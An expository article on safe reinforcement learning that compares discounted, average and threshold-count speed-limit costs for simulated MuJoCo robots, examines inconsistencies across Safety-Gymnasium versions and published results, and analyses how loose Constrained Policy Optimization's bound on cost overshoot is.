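# Constraint satisfaction and average-cost estimation in safe reinforcement learning

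## Rewards, costs and limits for simulated robots

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some other measured quantity under a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product. If the arm is free to try anything, it may break itself, damage the plant or hurt someone nearby.

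Most experiments use simulated robots that run. A speed limit is a natural test because their reward increases with speed, which the limit restricts. In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, for instance, Zhang and Ross (2021) trained running robots under the constraint that their average speed over a run stay below 2.0. To judge such a result, readers need to know what the robot is, which number counts as the cost, and how the costs of single steps are combined.

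### The simulated bodies

The robots are simulated in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch the ground. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and made it open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. The foundation maintains Gymnasium, a software library with ready-made tasks for these robots. Older experiments, including Zhang and Ross's, used Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym.

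HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional animal with one front leg and one back leg. Hopper is a single leg with a torso on top, and Walker2d has two legs. Ant stands on four legs in three dimensions, Humanoid has arms and legs, and Swimmer is a chain of three links in a pool. At every step the agent sets a torque, or turning force, at each motorised joint. It observes a list of numbers, mainly the positions and velocities of the body parts; Ant and Humanoid also receive contact forces. The list omits horizontal position by default, so the agent can observe its speed but not the distance it has travelled.

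The default settings below are for version 5 and come from the foundation's pages *Half Cheetah*, *Swimmer*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*. Earlier versions have somewhat different observation lists.

| Body | Torques | Observed numbers | Seconds per step | Fall that ends the episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 17 | 0.05 | none |
| Swimmer | 2 | 8 | 0.04 | none |
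| Hopper | 3 | 11 | 0.008 | torso height not above 0.7 m, or tilt of 0.2 radians or more |
| Walker2d | 6 | 17 | 0.008 | torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt of 1 radian or more |
| Ant | 8 | 105 | 0.05 | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | 17 | 348 | 0.015 | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m |

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps for every robot, which is 50 seconds of simulated time for HalfCheetah and 8 seconds for Hopper. Episodes may end much sooner for the four robots that can fall.

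The reward at each step is the forward speed times a weight, minus a penalty for large torques and, for Ant and Humanoid, a penalty for hard contacts. Bodies that can fall also get a bonus for every step they stay up, which is 1 for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant and 5 for Humanoid. A Humanoid moving at 2 metres per second gets 2.5 per step for its speed and 5 for being upright, so it can obey a speed limit and still keep most of its reward, whereas HalfCheetah gets almost all of its reward from running. The documentation calls the torque penalty a "control cost", but it is part of the reward and no limit applies to it.

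### Costs and the constrained problem

A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In this work the policy is a neural network that maps observations to torques. A trajectory, or episode, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is one run of the agent from a start state until it falls or reaches the maximum number of steps. The underlying model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of start states, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The ordinary learning problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π).

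A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a), a number that the environment reports at each step separately from the reward, and a cost limit b. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b,$$

where J_c(π) is the expected total (or average) cost under the policy. Achiam and colleagues allow any number of costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for a speed limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible.

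A designer can subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a fixed weight, as the simulators already do with torque. The torque weights are 0.5 for Ant, 0.1 for HalfCheetah, 0.001 for Hopper and 0.0001 for Swimmer. A designer can't tell from these weights how much torque a trained robot will use, so one with a definite target would have to train, measure, change the weight and train again, separately for each body. Achiam and colleagues argue that it is often more convenient to state the constraint itself than to design behaviour through the reward.

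Convenience is not the whole story, though. Take a robot with only two gaits, a walk at speed 1 and a run at speed 6, whose reward is its speed and whose average speed must not exceed 2. With a penalty of weight w on speed, each step is worth (1 − w) times the speed. If w is below 1 the robot always runs, and if w is above 1 it always walks. At exactly 1 every mixture of the two is equally good, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the right one. The constrained problem has a clear answer: run one step in five and walk the rest, for an average of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. (A designer could charge steeply for speeds above 2 instead, but that limits something other than average speed.)

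The toy case follows a general pattern. Without constraints, a finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises. With constraints, the best policy may need to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves that under M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. The toy robot also spends a fifth of its time at three times the permitted average, which the constraint allows.

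### Three ways to add up cost

Let a trajectory have T steps with costs c₀, c₁, …, c_{T−1}. The discounted cost multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less. The episodic cost is the plain sum. The average cost is the long-run cost per step. In expectation over trajectories,

$$J_{c,\gamma}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big],\qquad J_{c,\mathrm{ep}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t\Big],\qquad \rho_c(\pi)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}c_t\Big].$$

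No run lasts for ever, so experimenters estimate the average cost by dividing the total cost of a trajectory by its length.

Suppose the cost at each step is the robot's speed, and the robot moves at speeds 1, 3, 4 and 2 before it falls. Its episodic cost is 1 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 10 and its average cost is 10/4 = 2.5. With γ = 0.9, its discounted cost is 1 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.729 × 2, or about 8.40. The next table compares this run with one that has the same speeds in reverse order and one that goes through the original sequence twice.

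| Speeds | Discounted (γ = 0.9) | Episodic | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 8.40 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 8.76 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2, 1, 3, 4, 2 | 13.91 | 20 | 2.5 |

The order in which costs occur within an episode affects only the discounted cost. Episode length affects the discounted and episodic costs but not the average cost. A robot that runs too fast at every step can therefore have a low episodic cost if it falls early, so the average cost is the obvious choice for a speed limit.

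The gap is much wider over 1,000 steps. A robot moving at a steady speed of 2 has an average cost of 2, an episodic cost of 2,000 and, with γ = 0.99, a discounted cost of about 200. If it instead stands still for 500 steps and then runs at speed 4 for the other 500, the average and episodic costs stay the same, but the discounted cost drops to about 2.6. If it runs first and then stands still, the discounted cost is about 397. A limit of "2.0" or "200" therefore means little unless the reader knows which cost it applies to. Zhang and Ross note from older theory that (1 − γ) times the discounted cost approaches the average cost as γ approaches 1.

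### Origins in operations research

Research on constrained Markov decision processes began decades before neural-network robots. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces linear programming for Markov decision processes to three papers from 1960, and the study of added constraints to a chapter in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book. The method solves for the fraction of time x(s, a) that the system spends in state s taking action a. Average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of these fractions, so a cost limit is one more linear inequality. In *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (1983), Kallenberg called linear programming the only technique he knew of for such problems. Keith Ross, later a co-author of the 2021 speed-limit experiment, and Frederick Beutler soon added another, Lagrange relaxation, which puts a weight on the cost and searches for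 the right value. Derman had shown that an optimal policy can stay the same over time if the system settles into a single recurring set of states under every policy. Hordijk and Kallenberg (1984), in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, found that without that condition the best policy may have to change over time. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is now the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as dealing with a single controller that balances delays, losses and throughput.

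Linear programming needs known transition probabilities and a variable for every pair of state and action, which is practical for a small queue. A Humanoid state consists of 348 continuous numbers, so the states cannot be listed one by one. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, cite the need to generalise over large state spaces as the reason for using function approximation, here neural networks. The usual procedure is then to start with some policy, run it, and improve it a little at a time.

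### State distribution, advantage and KL divergence

Improving a policy step by step requires predicting the effect of each change before running the changed policy. These predictions rely mostly on three quantities.

The state distribution records where the agent spends its time under a given policy. It has an average form and a discounted form:

$$d_{\pi}(s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{p_0(s)+p_1(s)+\dots+p_{N-1}(s)}{N},\qquad d_{\pi,\gamma}(s)=(1-\gamma)\big[p_0(s)+\gamma\,p_1(s)+\gamma^2 p_2(s)+\dots\big],$$

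where p_t(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t.

The average cost is then the expected value of c(s, a) when s comes from d_π and a from the policy. The discounted cost is the same expectation under d_{π,γ}, divided by 1 − γ. Zhang and Ross assume Derman's condition of a single recurring set of states, under which the average cost does not depend on where the robot starts, though the discounted cost still does. A new policy changes which states the robot visits as well as its actions in them, but all the data come from the old policy's states.

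The advantage measures how much better, or costlier, one action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. For the discounted cost, let V(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Then

$$A_c^{\pi}(s,a)=Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)-V_c^{\pi}(s).$$

If the policy incurs an average cost of 20 from some state, and a hard push with the back leg raises that to 23, the push has a cost advantage of +3. The cost advantage in any state averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The reward advantage is defined the same way, with rewards in place of costs.

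In the average-cost setting, an undiscounted sum of costs would generally grow without bound, so Zhang and Ross subtract the long-run average at every step. They define V as the expected sum of c(s_t, a_t) − ρ_c(π), and change Q in the same way. For example, suppose the cost at each step is the robot's speed, and the robot moves at speeds 0 and 1 before settling at 2. V at the start state is then (0 − 2) + (1 − 2) = −3, because the slow start adds 3 fewer units of cost than moving at speed 2 from the beginning.

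The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy π′ has moved from the current one in a given state:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

For continuous torques, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the current policy picks between two actions at 50/50, the divergence is about 0.02 when the new policy picks at 60/40 and about 0.37 when it picks at 90/10. Algorithms average the divergence over the states that the current policy visits and keep that average small, so that predictions made from the old data stay roughly right.

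### An expectation seen through samples

The limit in a CMDP applies to an expectation, an average over every start and every random choice the agent might make. For a neural network in a physics simulator nobody can work this out exactly. One can only run the policy n times, compute the cost of each trajectory and take the mean:

$$\hat J_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_c(\tau_i).$$

Zhang and Ross paused every 100,000 training steps to test the policy with ten runs, each lasting until the robot fell or reached 1,000 steps. They held the policy fixed and switched off its random choices, so the runs differed mainly in the small random disturbance of the start position and velocity. Runs can still turn out very differently. In a separate test without a speed limit, they ran a Humanoid agent trained on discounted reward ten times, with a limit of 10,000 steps per run. The runs lasted from 108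 to 4,806 steps, with a median of 452.5.

A mean speed of 1.9 over ten runs is therefore evidence that the expected speed is below 2.0, and the strength of that evidence depends on the bias and variance of the estimate. The learning algorithm, like the experimenter, has only an estimate of the true expected cost. Zhang, Vuong and Ross list sampling error first among the errors in CPO, the constrained algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, and their own method is also subject to it.

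## How a speed limit is written as a cost

Researchers have written speed limits for these robots in three main ways. Zhang and colleagues used the robot's speed at each step as the cost and limited the discounted sum. Zhang and Ross limited the average speed over a run. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts the steps on which the robot exceeds a threshold speed. A robot can satisfy one of these limits and badly break another.

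### Discounted speed

The discounted version dates from 2020, when Zhang and colleagues needed tasks to test FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space), their algorithm for learning under a cost limit. For a robot that moves along a straight line, the cost of a step is |v_x|, its forward speed without the sign. For a robot that can move around a plane, the cost is

$$c=\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2},$$

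where v_x and v_y are the forward and sideways velocities. Running backwards or sideways costs as much as running forwards, although only forward movement earns reward.

The limit for each body is half the cost that a robot with that body incurs after a million steps of training with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that maximises reward and ignores cost. This cost is a sum of speeds discounted with γ = 0.99, so the limits are much larger than the speeds they represent. Multiplying a limit by 1 − γ, or 0.01, gives a weighted mean speed, because the weights 1, 0.99, 0.99², … add up to almost exactly 100 over 1,000 steps.

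| Body | FOCOPS cost limit | Weighted mean speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 103.12 | 1.03 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1.52 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 0.20 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 0.25 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 0.82 |

The first 100 steps carry 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the weight. They cover the first 5 seconds of a 50-second episode for HalfCheetah and the first 0.8 seconds for Hopper. The limit of 151.99 would allow a HalfCheetah to stand still for 5 seconds and then run at 4.15 for the remaining 45, with an undiscounted average speed of about 3.7. The robot has no particular incentive to wait, however, because FOCOPS discounts reward at the same rate.

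The conversion also assumes that the robot doesn't fall. If it falls early, the missing steps count as steps at speed zero, so the low Humanoid figure of 0.20 may reflect how soon the PPO robot fell more than how fast it ran.

The costs in the published results appear to be discounted, like those inside the algorithm. The paper's pseudocode averages the sum of γᵗcₜ over episodes, and its settings include a cost discount of 0.99. The results are consistent with this. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS reached a total reward of about 1,612 at a cost of about 152. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a torque penalty, so its speeds must have added up to at least 1,612 over the episode. A plain sum of speeds could not be 152, but a discounted sum could. A reward of 1,612 over 1,000 steps implies a mean speed of at least 1.61, which is close to the weighted mean of 1.52 implied by a discounted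 cost of 152.

Because reward and cost overlap in this way, HalfCheetah's discounted reward can never exceed its discounted cost. A cost limit of 151.99 therefore also caps the discounted reward, which the algorithm tries to maximise. Two robots that both reach this cap can still get quite different published scores, because the published reward is an undiscounted sum. The last 900 steps carry 90% of the weight in that sum, but only 37% in the discounted one.

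Anyone who reuses these limits has to check how the new code adds up cost. OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has its own version of FOCOPS, which compares the limit with the cost of a whole episode. If someone used that code with a speed cost and a limit of 151.99, a robot that stayed up for 1,000 steps would have to average at most 0.152 metres per second, a tenth of what the original limit allowed.

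### Average speed

Zhang and Ross applied the same average-speed limit of 2.0 to Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the three simulated robots they tested. An average gives every step equal weight, so the first 100 steps of a full-length run count for 10% of the total, compared with 63% under a discount factor of 0.99.

This limit is by far the easiest to read because it is a speed in metres per second. It also makes scores easy to check, since a HalfCheetah that obeys it can score at most 2,000 over 1,000 steps, whatever algorithm trained it.

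With a limit on average speed, slow steps can offset fast ones, as in the example of the robot with two gaits. If a robot's average speed is m, up to m/v of its steps can be at speed v or above, by Markov's inequality. An average limit of 2.0 therefore allows a robot to spend a fifth of its time at 10 if it stands still for the rest.

### Steps above a threshold

For years, researchers had to build speed-limit tasks from the ordinary running tasks. Speed-limit tasks were widely used but had no official library, according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* page. The FOCOPS instructions on GitHub are typical in having the user run the standard Humanoid task with an added option called "velocity".

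Safety-Gymnasium packaged the tasks with a ready-made cost. It is a benchmark, that is, a set of standard tasks on which researchers can compare algorithms, and its velocity tasks cover the same six bodies as FOCOPS. The cost, however, is different:

$$c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v>v_{\text{threshold}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A step has a cost of 1 if the speed is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so a speed just above the threshold has the same cost as one at five times the threshold. The sum over an episode is the number of violations.

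The main text of Ji and colleagues' paper describes the cost as the speed itself, but the appendix gives the zero-or-one formula. Their results agree with the appendix. On HalfCheetah, an unconstrained PPO robot earned a reward of 7,014 at a cost of 933. If the cost were the speed, it would be at least 7,014.

They also define the cost limit for a discounted sum, as most of the theory does, but report costs as plain sums. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, a discounted sum cannot exceed 100, whereas the reported costs for unconstrained PPO were 171 on Swimmer, 543 on Hopper and between 900 and 960 on the other four bodies.

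The limit on this count was 25 for every robot. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that lets the robot exceed the threshold 2.5% of the time, which is 1.25 seconds for HalfCheetah and 0.2 seconds for Hopper. Many papers use the same value by convention, but the task does not require it. The FOCOPS code in FSRL, another library, has a default limit of 10.

In a count-based task, "the limit" could mean either the speed threshold, in metres per second, or the cost limit, in steps. A paper that gives only the cost limit of 25 steps leaves out how fast the robot may go.

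### How Safety-Gymnasium measures speed

Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation defines speed in the formula as |v_x| for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which can only move along a line. For Ant and Humanoid, which can turn, the benchmark uses the planar speed √(v_x² + v_y²), as FOCOPS did. An Ant that moves forwards at 2 and sideways at 2 has a planar speed of 2.83, which exceeds the current Ant threshold of 2.6222, even though the robot earns reward only for its forward speed of 2.

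Planar speed makes sense for a safety limit because the danger to something in the robot's path doesn't depend on which way the robot was supposed to be going. Also, if only v_x counted, an Ant could drift sideways at any speed without incurring a cost.

Swimmer is the exception, because it can move in two dimensions but the benchmark counts only its forward velocity. According to the documentation, this is because Swimmer moves by oscillating, which also produces sideways velocity. A limit on planar speed would penalise the stroke that moves it forwards. For example, if Swimmer moves forwards at 0.1 while its body swings sideways at 0.3, its planar speed is 0.32, which is above the current threshold of 0.2282 even though its forward speed is well below it.

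The FOCOPS results suggest that this is a real problem. Zhang and colleagues stated the planar formula for robots that move in a plane, without an exception for Swimmer. Their trained Swimmer had a total reward of about 32 over 1,000 steps, so it advanced at roughly 0.03 metres per second. Its discounted cost of about 25 corresponds to a weighted mean speed of 0.25, some eight times as much. Most of the speed it paid for was not forward progress. (Some of it may have been backward movement, which |v_x| would count as well.)

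### Two sets of thresholds

The velocity tasks come in two versions, which differ in their thresholds. Safety-Gymnasium lists both sets, in metres per second:

| Body | Version 0 | Version 1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 | +98% |
| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 | +2% |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 | −40% |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 | +37% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 | +11% |
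| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 | +371% |

According to the documentation, each threshold is half the maximum velocity that a robot trained with PPO reached after a million training steps. The current thresholds therefore imply maximum velocities of about 1.5 for Hopper, 2.8 for Humanoid and 6.4 for HalfCheetah. The version history lists the old thresholds but gives no reason for the change.

The change from version 0 to version 1 hardly matters for Ant, but for Hopper and Humanoid it can reverse whether the same policy counts as safe. A Hopper moving at a steady 0.5 has 1,000 violations in a full episode under version 0 and none under version 1. A Humanoid moving at a steady 2.0 has none under version 0 and 1,000 under version 1.

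Rewards are not comparable either, because the threshold largely determines how much reward a safe robot can earn. A Hopper that stays within the threshold for 1,000 steps can earn at most about 1,373 under version 0 and 1,740 under version 1, including its bonus for staying upright. For Humanoid, the maximum falls from about 7,934 to 6,769. A newer algorithm could therefore appear to beat an older one on Hopper and lose to it on Humanoid purely because the two papers used different versions.

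These ceilings help identify the version when a paper does not state it. Ji and colleagues label their tasks "HopperVel", "HumanoidVel" and so on, without a number. Their best constrained Hopper earned a reward of 1,716 with 5 violations, which fits version 1 but is impossible under version 0 unless those few steps were absurdly fast. Their HalfCheetah results do not fit the documented task. One constrained algorithm earned 3,337 with an average of 1.09 violations, but the version 1 ceiling is about 3,210, and a single fast step could not plausibly supply the other 127 points. That run may have used a different threshold, or the reward and the cost may have come from different test runs.

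Version 1 of the velocity tasks is still current. The tasks are versioned separately from the software package. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* shows that package 0.2.0 introduced the version 1 tasks in 2023 and that none of the later releases on the list changes them. Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium* lists 13 package versions, the newest being 1.2.1 from August 2023, and pepy.tech's download statistics page, *safety-gymnasium*, still showed 13 in June 2026. The benchmark therefore had no new release in 2025 or the first half of 2026, and the thresholds did not change.

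The old tasks are still in use, though. Package 0.1.0b0, which predates the change, had 552 downloads in the quarter before that count, or 4.6% of the total. Some of those were automated, so the number of people who still train robots on the old thresholds is probably smaller. The full task name ends in "v0" or "v1", which shows which version was used, so it would help if papers included it.

### Three robots under three limits

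To compare the definitions directly, set all of them to a speed of 2. The average speed may then be at most 2, the discounted cost at most 200 with γ = 0.99, and the number of steps above 2 at most 25. Now take three robots, each of which completes 1,000 steps:

- The first alternates between speeds 4 and 0, starting with 4.
- The second moves at a steady 2.1.
- The third moves at 1.9 for 975 steps and then sprints at 10 for the last 25.

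| Robot | Average speed (limit 2) | Discounted speed (limit 200) | Steps above 2 (limit 25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternates 4 and 0 | 2.0, met | 201.0, exceeded | 500, exceeded |
| Steady 2.1 | 2.1, exceeded | 210.0, exceeded | 1,000, exceeded |
| 1.9, then a sprint at 10 | 2.1, exceeded | 190.0, met | 25, met |

The alternating robot meets the average limit exactly but commits twenty times the permitted number of violations. It slightly exceeds the discounted limit, but only because it starts with a fast step. If it started with a slow step, its discounted cost would be 199.0, which is within the limit.

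The steady robot exceeds the average limit by only 5%, but it has the worst count of the three because it violates the limit at every step. Slowing down by just over 5%, to 1.99, would reduce its count from 1,000 to 0. A count can therefore make a small difference in speed look large, particularly since a robot rewarded for speed has an incentive to run just below the threshold.

The sprinting robot reaches the highest speed of the three but passes two of the tests. Its sprint adds little to the discounted cost because it comes at the end. The same sprint in the first 25 steps would raise the discounted cost to about 370. The sprint adds only 25 violations to the count, which is just within the limit. A speed of 10 is plausible for HalfCheetah. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* reports a total reward of 11,489 for a robot trained with SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), an algorithm that ignores cost.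 Earning that reward requires an average speed of at least 11.5.

Neither kind of limit can easily replace the other. By Markov's inequality, a limit on average speed would have to be as low as 0.05 to guarantee that a robot exceeds a speed of 2 on at most 2.5% of its steps. A limit of 25 violations limits the average speed only if the robot has a top speed. With a top speed of 11.5, a robot could average 2.24 by spending 975 steps at 2 and 25 at 11.5.

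### Limits taken from trained robots

None of these speed limits is based on a danger to the robot or to bystanders. Zhang and Ross introduce theirs "for safety reasons" but do not derive the figure of 2.0 from any such danger. The other two definitions set the limit at half the speed reached by a robot trained with PPO.

A useful test needs a limit that restrains the robot, and the six bodies differ greatly in speed. A threshold of 3.21 suits HalfCheetah, but Swimmer would never reach it. Setting each limit at half the robot's unconstrained speed should restrain every body without making the task hopeless. A uniform limit of 2.0 is about 31% of HalfCheetah's PPO speed, 38% of Ant's and 71% of Humanoid's, based on the speeds used to set the current thresholds, so it restricts Humanoid much less than HalfCheetah.

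The choice of half the unconstrained cost as the limit is arbitrary. In the FOCOPS experiments, Zhang and colleagues also trained robots with limits at 25% and 75% of that cost, and found that the algorithm could learn policies that satisfied the constraint at each level.

A more serious problem is that "half of what PPO does" varies between measurements. FOCOPS and Safety-Gymnasium both used robots trained with PPO for a million steps, yet for HalfCheetah the FOCOPS limit is a weighted mean speed of 1.52 and the Safety-Gymnasium threshold is 3.21. Part of the gap arises because FOCOPS halves a mean dominated by the first few seconds, when the robot is still getting up to speed, whereas Safety-Gymnasium halves a maximum. But the thresholds also changed a great deal between versions 0 and 1 of the same benchmark.

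Even the benchmark's own PPO results do not match its current thresholds. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the unconstrained HalfCheetah must have averaged at least 7.0, which is more than the maximum speed of 6.4 used to set its threshold. The Humanoid must have averaged at least 3.3, against a maximum of 2.8. Longer training or better settings would explain this. Swimmer has the opposite mismatch. Its unconstrained forward speed averaged about 0.12, so the threshold of 0.2282 is nearly twice that, and the robot exceeds it only during the fast part of its stroke. This probably explains why its unconstrained cost was just 171.

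A limit that constrains a robot trained with PPO may also have little effect on one trained with another algorithm. This is clearest on Humanoid, where OmniSafe's results give a cost of 960 for unconstrained PPO but only 41, with a standard deviation of 50, for unconstrained SAC. The SAC robot's total reward of 6,040 came mostly from staying upright, and its cost was already close to the limit of 25 without any constraint. A safe version of SAC that reduced the cost to 25 would therefore have achieved far less than a safe version of PPO that did the same, but the usual tables would show only that both met the limit.

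To base the limit on a hazard, a designer would start from the harm. In a collision, for instance, impact energy grows with the square of the speed. The alternating robot above has the same average speed as one that moves steadily at 2, but its average squared speed is 8, compared with 4 for the steady robot. A designer worried about collisions could use the squared speed as the cost, or could set the threshold at the highest speed from which the robot can stop in time. The algorithms would work just as well with either choice.

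Two algorithms can be compared fairly under an arbitrary speed limit if they face the same robot, cost and limit. But meeting that limit doesn't show that the robot is safe. A cost below 25 on HalfCheetah means that the robot rarely exceeded 3.21 metres per second, which is half the top speed of one particular PPO robot. Nobody has tried to answer whether that speed is safe for such a machine.

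## Constrained policy optimisation with a discounted cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trains a neural-network policy in many small updates and tries to keep it within the cost limit after each one. This matters for a real robot, which has to run every intermediate policy as well as the final one. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm with a guarantee of this kind, and proved a bound on how far a single update can overshoot the limit. The proof is sound, but with the usual settings the bound is too loose to be a useful safeguard.

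Each update begins by running the current policy π on the robot to collect a batch of trajectories. The algorithm must then choose a new policy π′ that earns more reward and still meets the cost limit. It uses the batch to predict each candidate policy's cost.

### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The prediction rests on an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. For any two policies,

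$$J_{c,\gamma}(\pi')-J_{c,\gamma}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi',\gamma},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The difference in discounted cost between the new and old policies equals the average of the old policy's cost advantages over the new policy's states and actions, divided by 1 − γ.

We prove this by adding up the old policy's advantages along a trajectory of the new policy, with weight γᵗ at step t. The advantage of the action at step t is the expected value of c(s_t, a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V(s) is the old policy's expected discounted cost from state s onwards. In the sum, the V terms for every state after s₀ cancel, which leaves the new policy's discounted cost minus V(s₀). The expected value of V(s₀) is the old policy's discounted cost.

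The identity is exact, but it requires the states that the new policy would visit, and nobody has those yet. CPO uses the old policy's states instead:

$$L_c(\pi')=J_{c,\gamma}(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi,\gamma},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

This estimate is the surrogate cost. Differences in the new policy's actions are easier to correct for than differences in the states it visits, because the algorithm can weight each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s). An action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double. The reward has a surrogate of the same form.

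The reward surrogate matches the true expected reward in value and gradient at π′ = π, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and the cost surrogate matches the true expected cost in the same way. Both surrogates are therefore accurate for small policy changes and less accurate for larger ones.

Suppose a robot pushes hard with probability p at each of two steps. Two hard pushes in a row cost 10 and anything else costs nothing, so the expected cost, ignoring discounting, is 10p². At p = 0.1 the cost is 0.1. If p rises to 0.2, the true cost is 0.4 but the surrogate gives 0.3. The surrogate includes the extra pushes at each step, but its estimate for the second step still uses the old policy's probability of a hard first push, which is half the new one. If p rises only to 0.11, the true cost is 0.121 and the surrogate gives 0.120.

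### The trust region and the worst case

CPO therefore considers only policies close to the current one. Its trust region contains the policies whose KL divergence from π, averaged over the states that π visits, is at most δ. A typical δ is 0.01. In the two-push example this lets p rise from 0.1 to about 0.145, where the surrogate gives 0.19 and the true cost is 0.21. The exact CPO update is

$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi,\gamma},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_c(\pi')\le b,\quad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi)\le\delta.$$

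Without the cost constraint, this is the update of an older algorithm, TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization).

The surrogate's error comes entirely from using the wrong states. It depends on how much the two state distributions differ and on how much is at stake in each state. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. Then

$$\big|J_{c,\gamma}(\pi')-L_c(\pi')\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big|d_{\pi',\gamma}(s)-d_{\pi,\gamma}(s)\big|.$$

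Achiam and colleagues prove that the sum is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies, which in each state is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Earlier bounds used the largest distance in any state, whereas a trust region limits only the average. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so its average is at most √(δ/2). Since the surrogate cost is at most b, the true cost satisfies

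$$J_{c,\gamma}(\pi')\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The denominator has two factors of 1 − γ. One arises because costs build up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the other because a changed action can affect which states the robot visits for roughly that long. With γ = 0.99, each factor multiplies the error by 100.

By the same argument, if the old policy meets the surrogate constraint, an update can reduce the expected reward by at most the same expression, with ε computed from reward advantages.

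### What the guarantee is worth

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is about 1,400ε, or 140 if ε is 0.1. On the HalfCheetah speed task, where the discounted limit is about 152, the cost could reach about 292. This corresponds to a weighted mean speed of 2.92 metres per second, compared with 1.52 at the limit.

An ε of 0.1 is optimistic. It means that the new policy's choices change the expected future cost by at most 0.1 in any state, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of the limit. With ε = 1 the bound is about 1,550, which is higher than the cost of 1,150 for a HalfCheetah running at 11.5 metres per second throughout, about as fast as the unconstrained SAC robot.

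The bound becomes uninformative even sooner when the cost counts violations. With a limit of 25 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 165, but a discounted count never exceeds 100, so even a policy that violates the speed threshold at every step satisfies it.

Rescaling the costs doesn't reduce the excess relative to the limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) multiplies all discounted totals by 1 − γ, so its bound has only one factor of 1 − γ in the denominator. If ε keeps its original units, the excess of 140 on a limit of 152 becomes 1.40 on a limit of 1.52.

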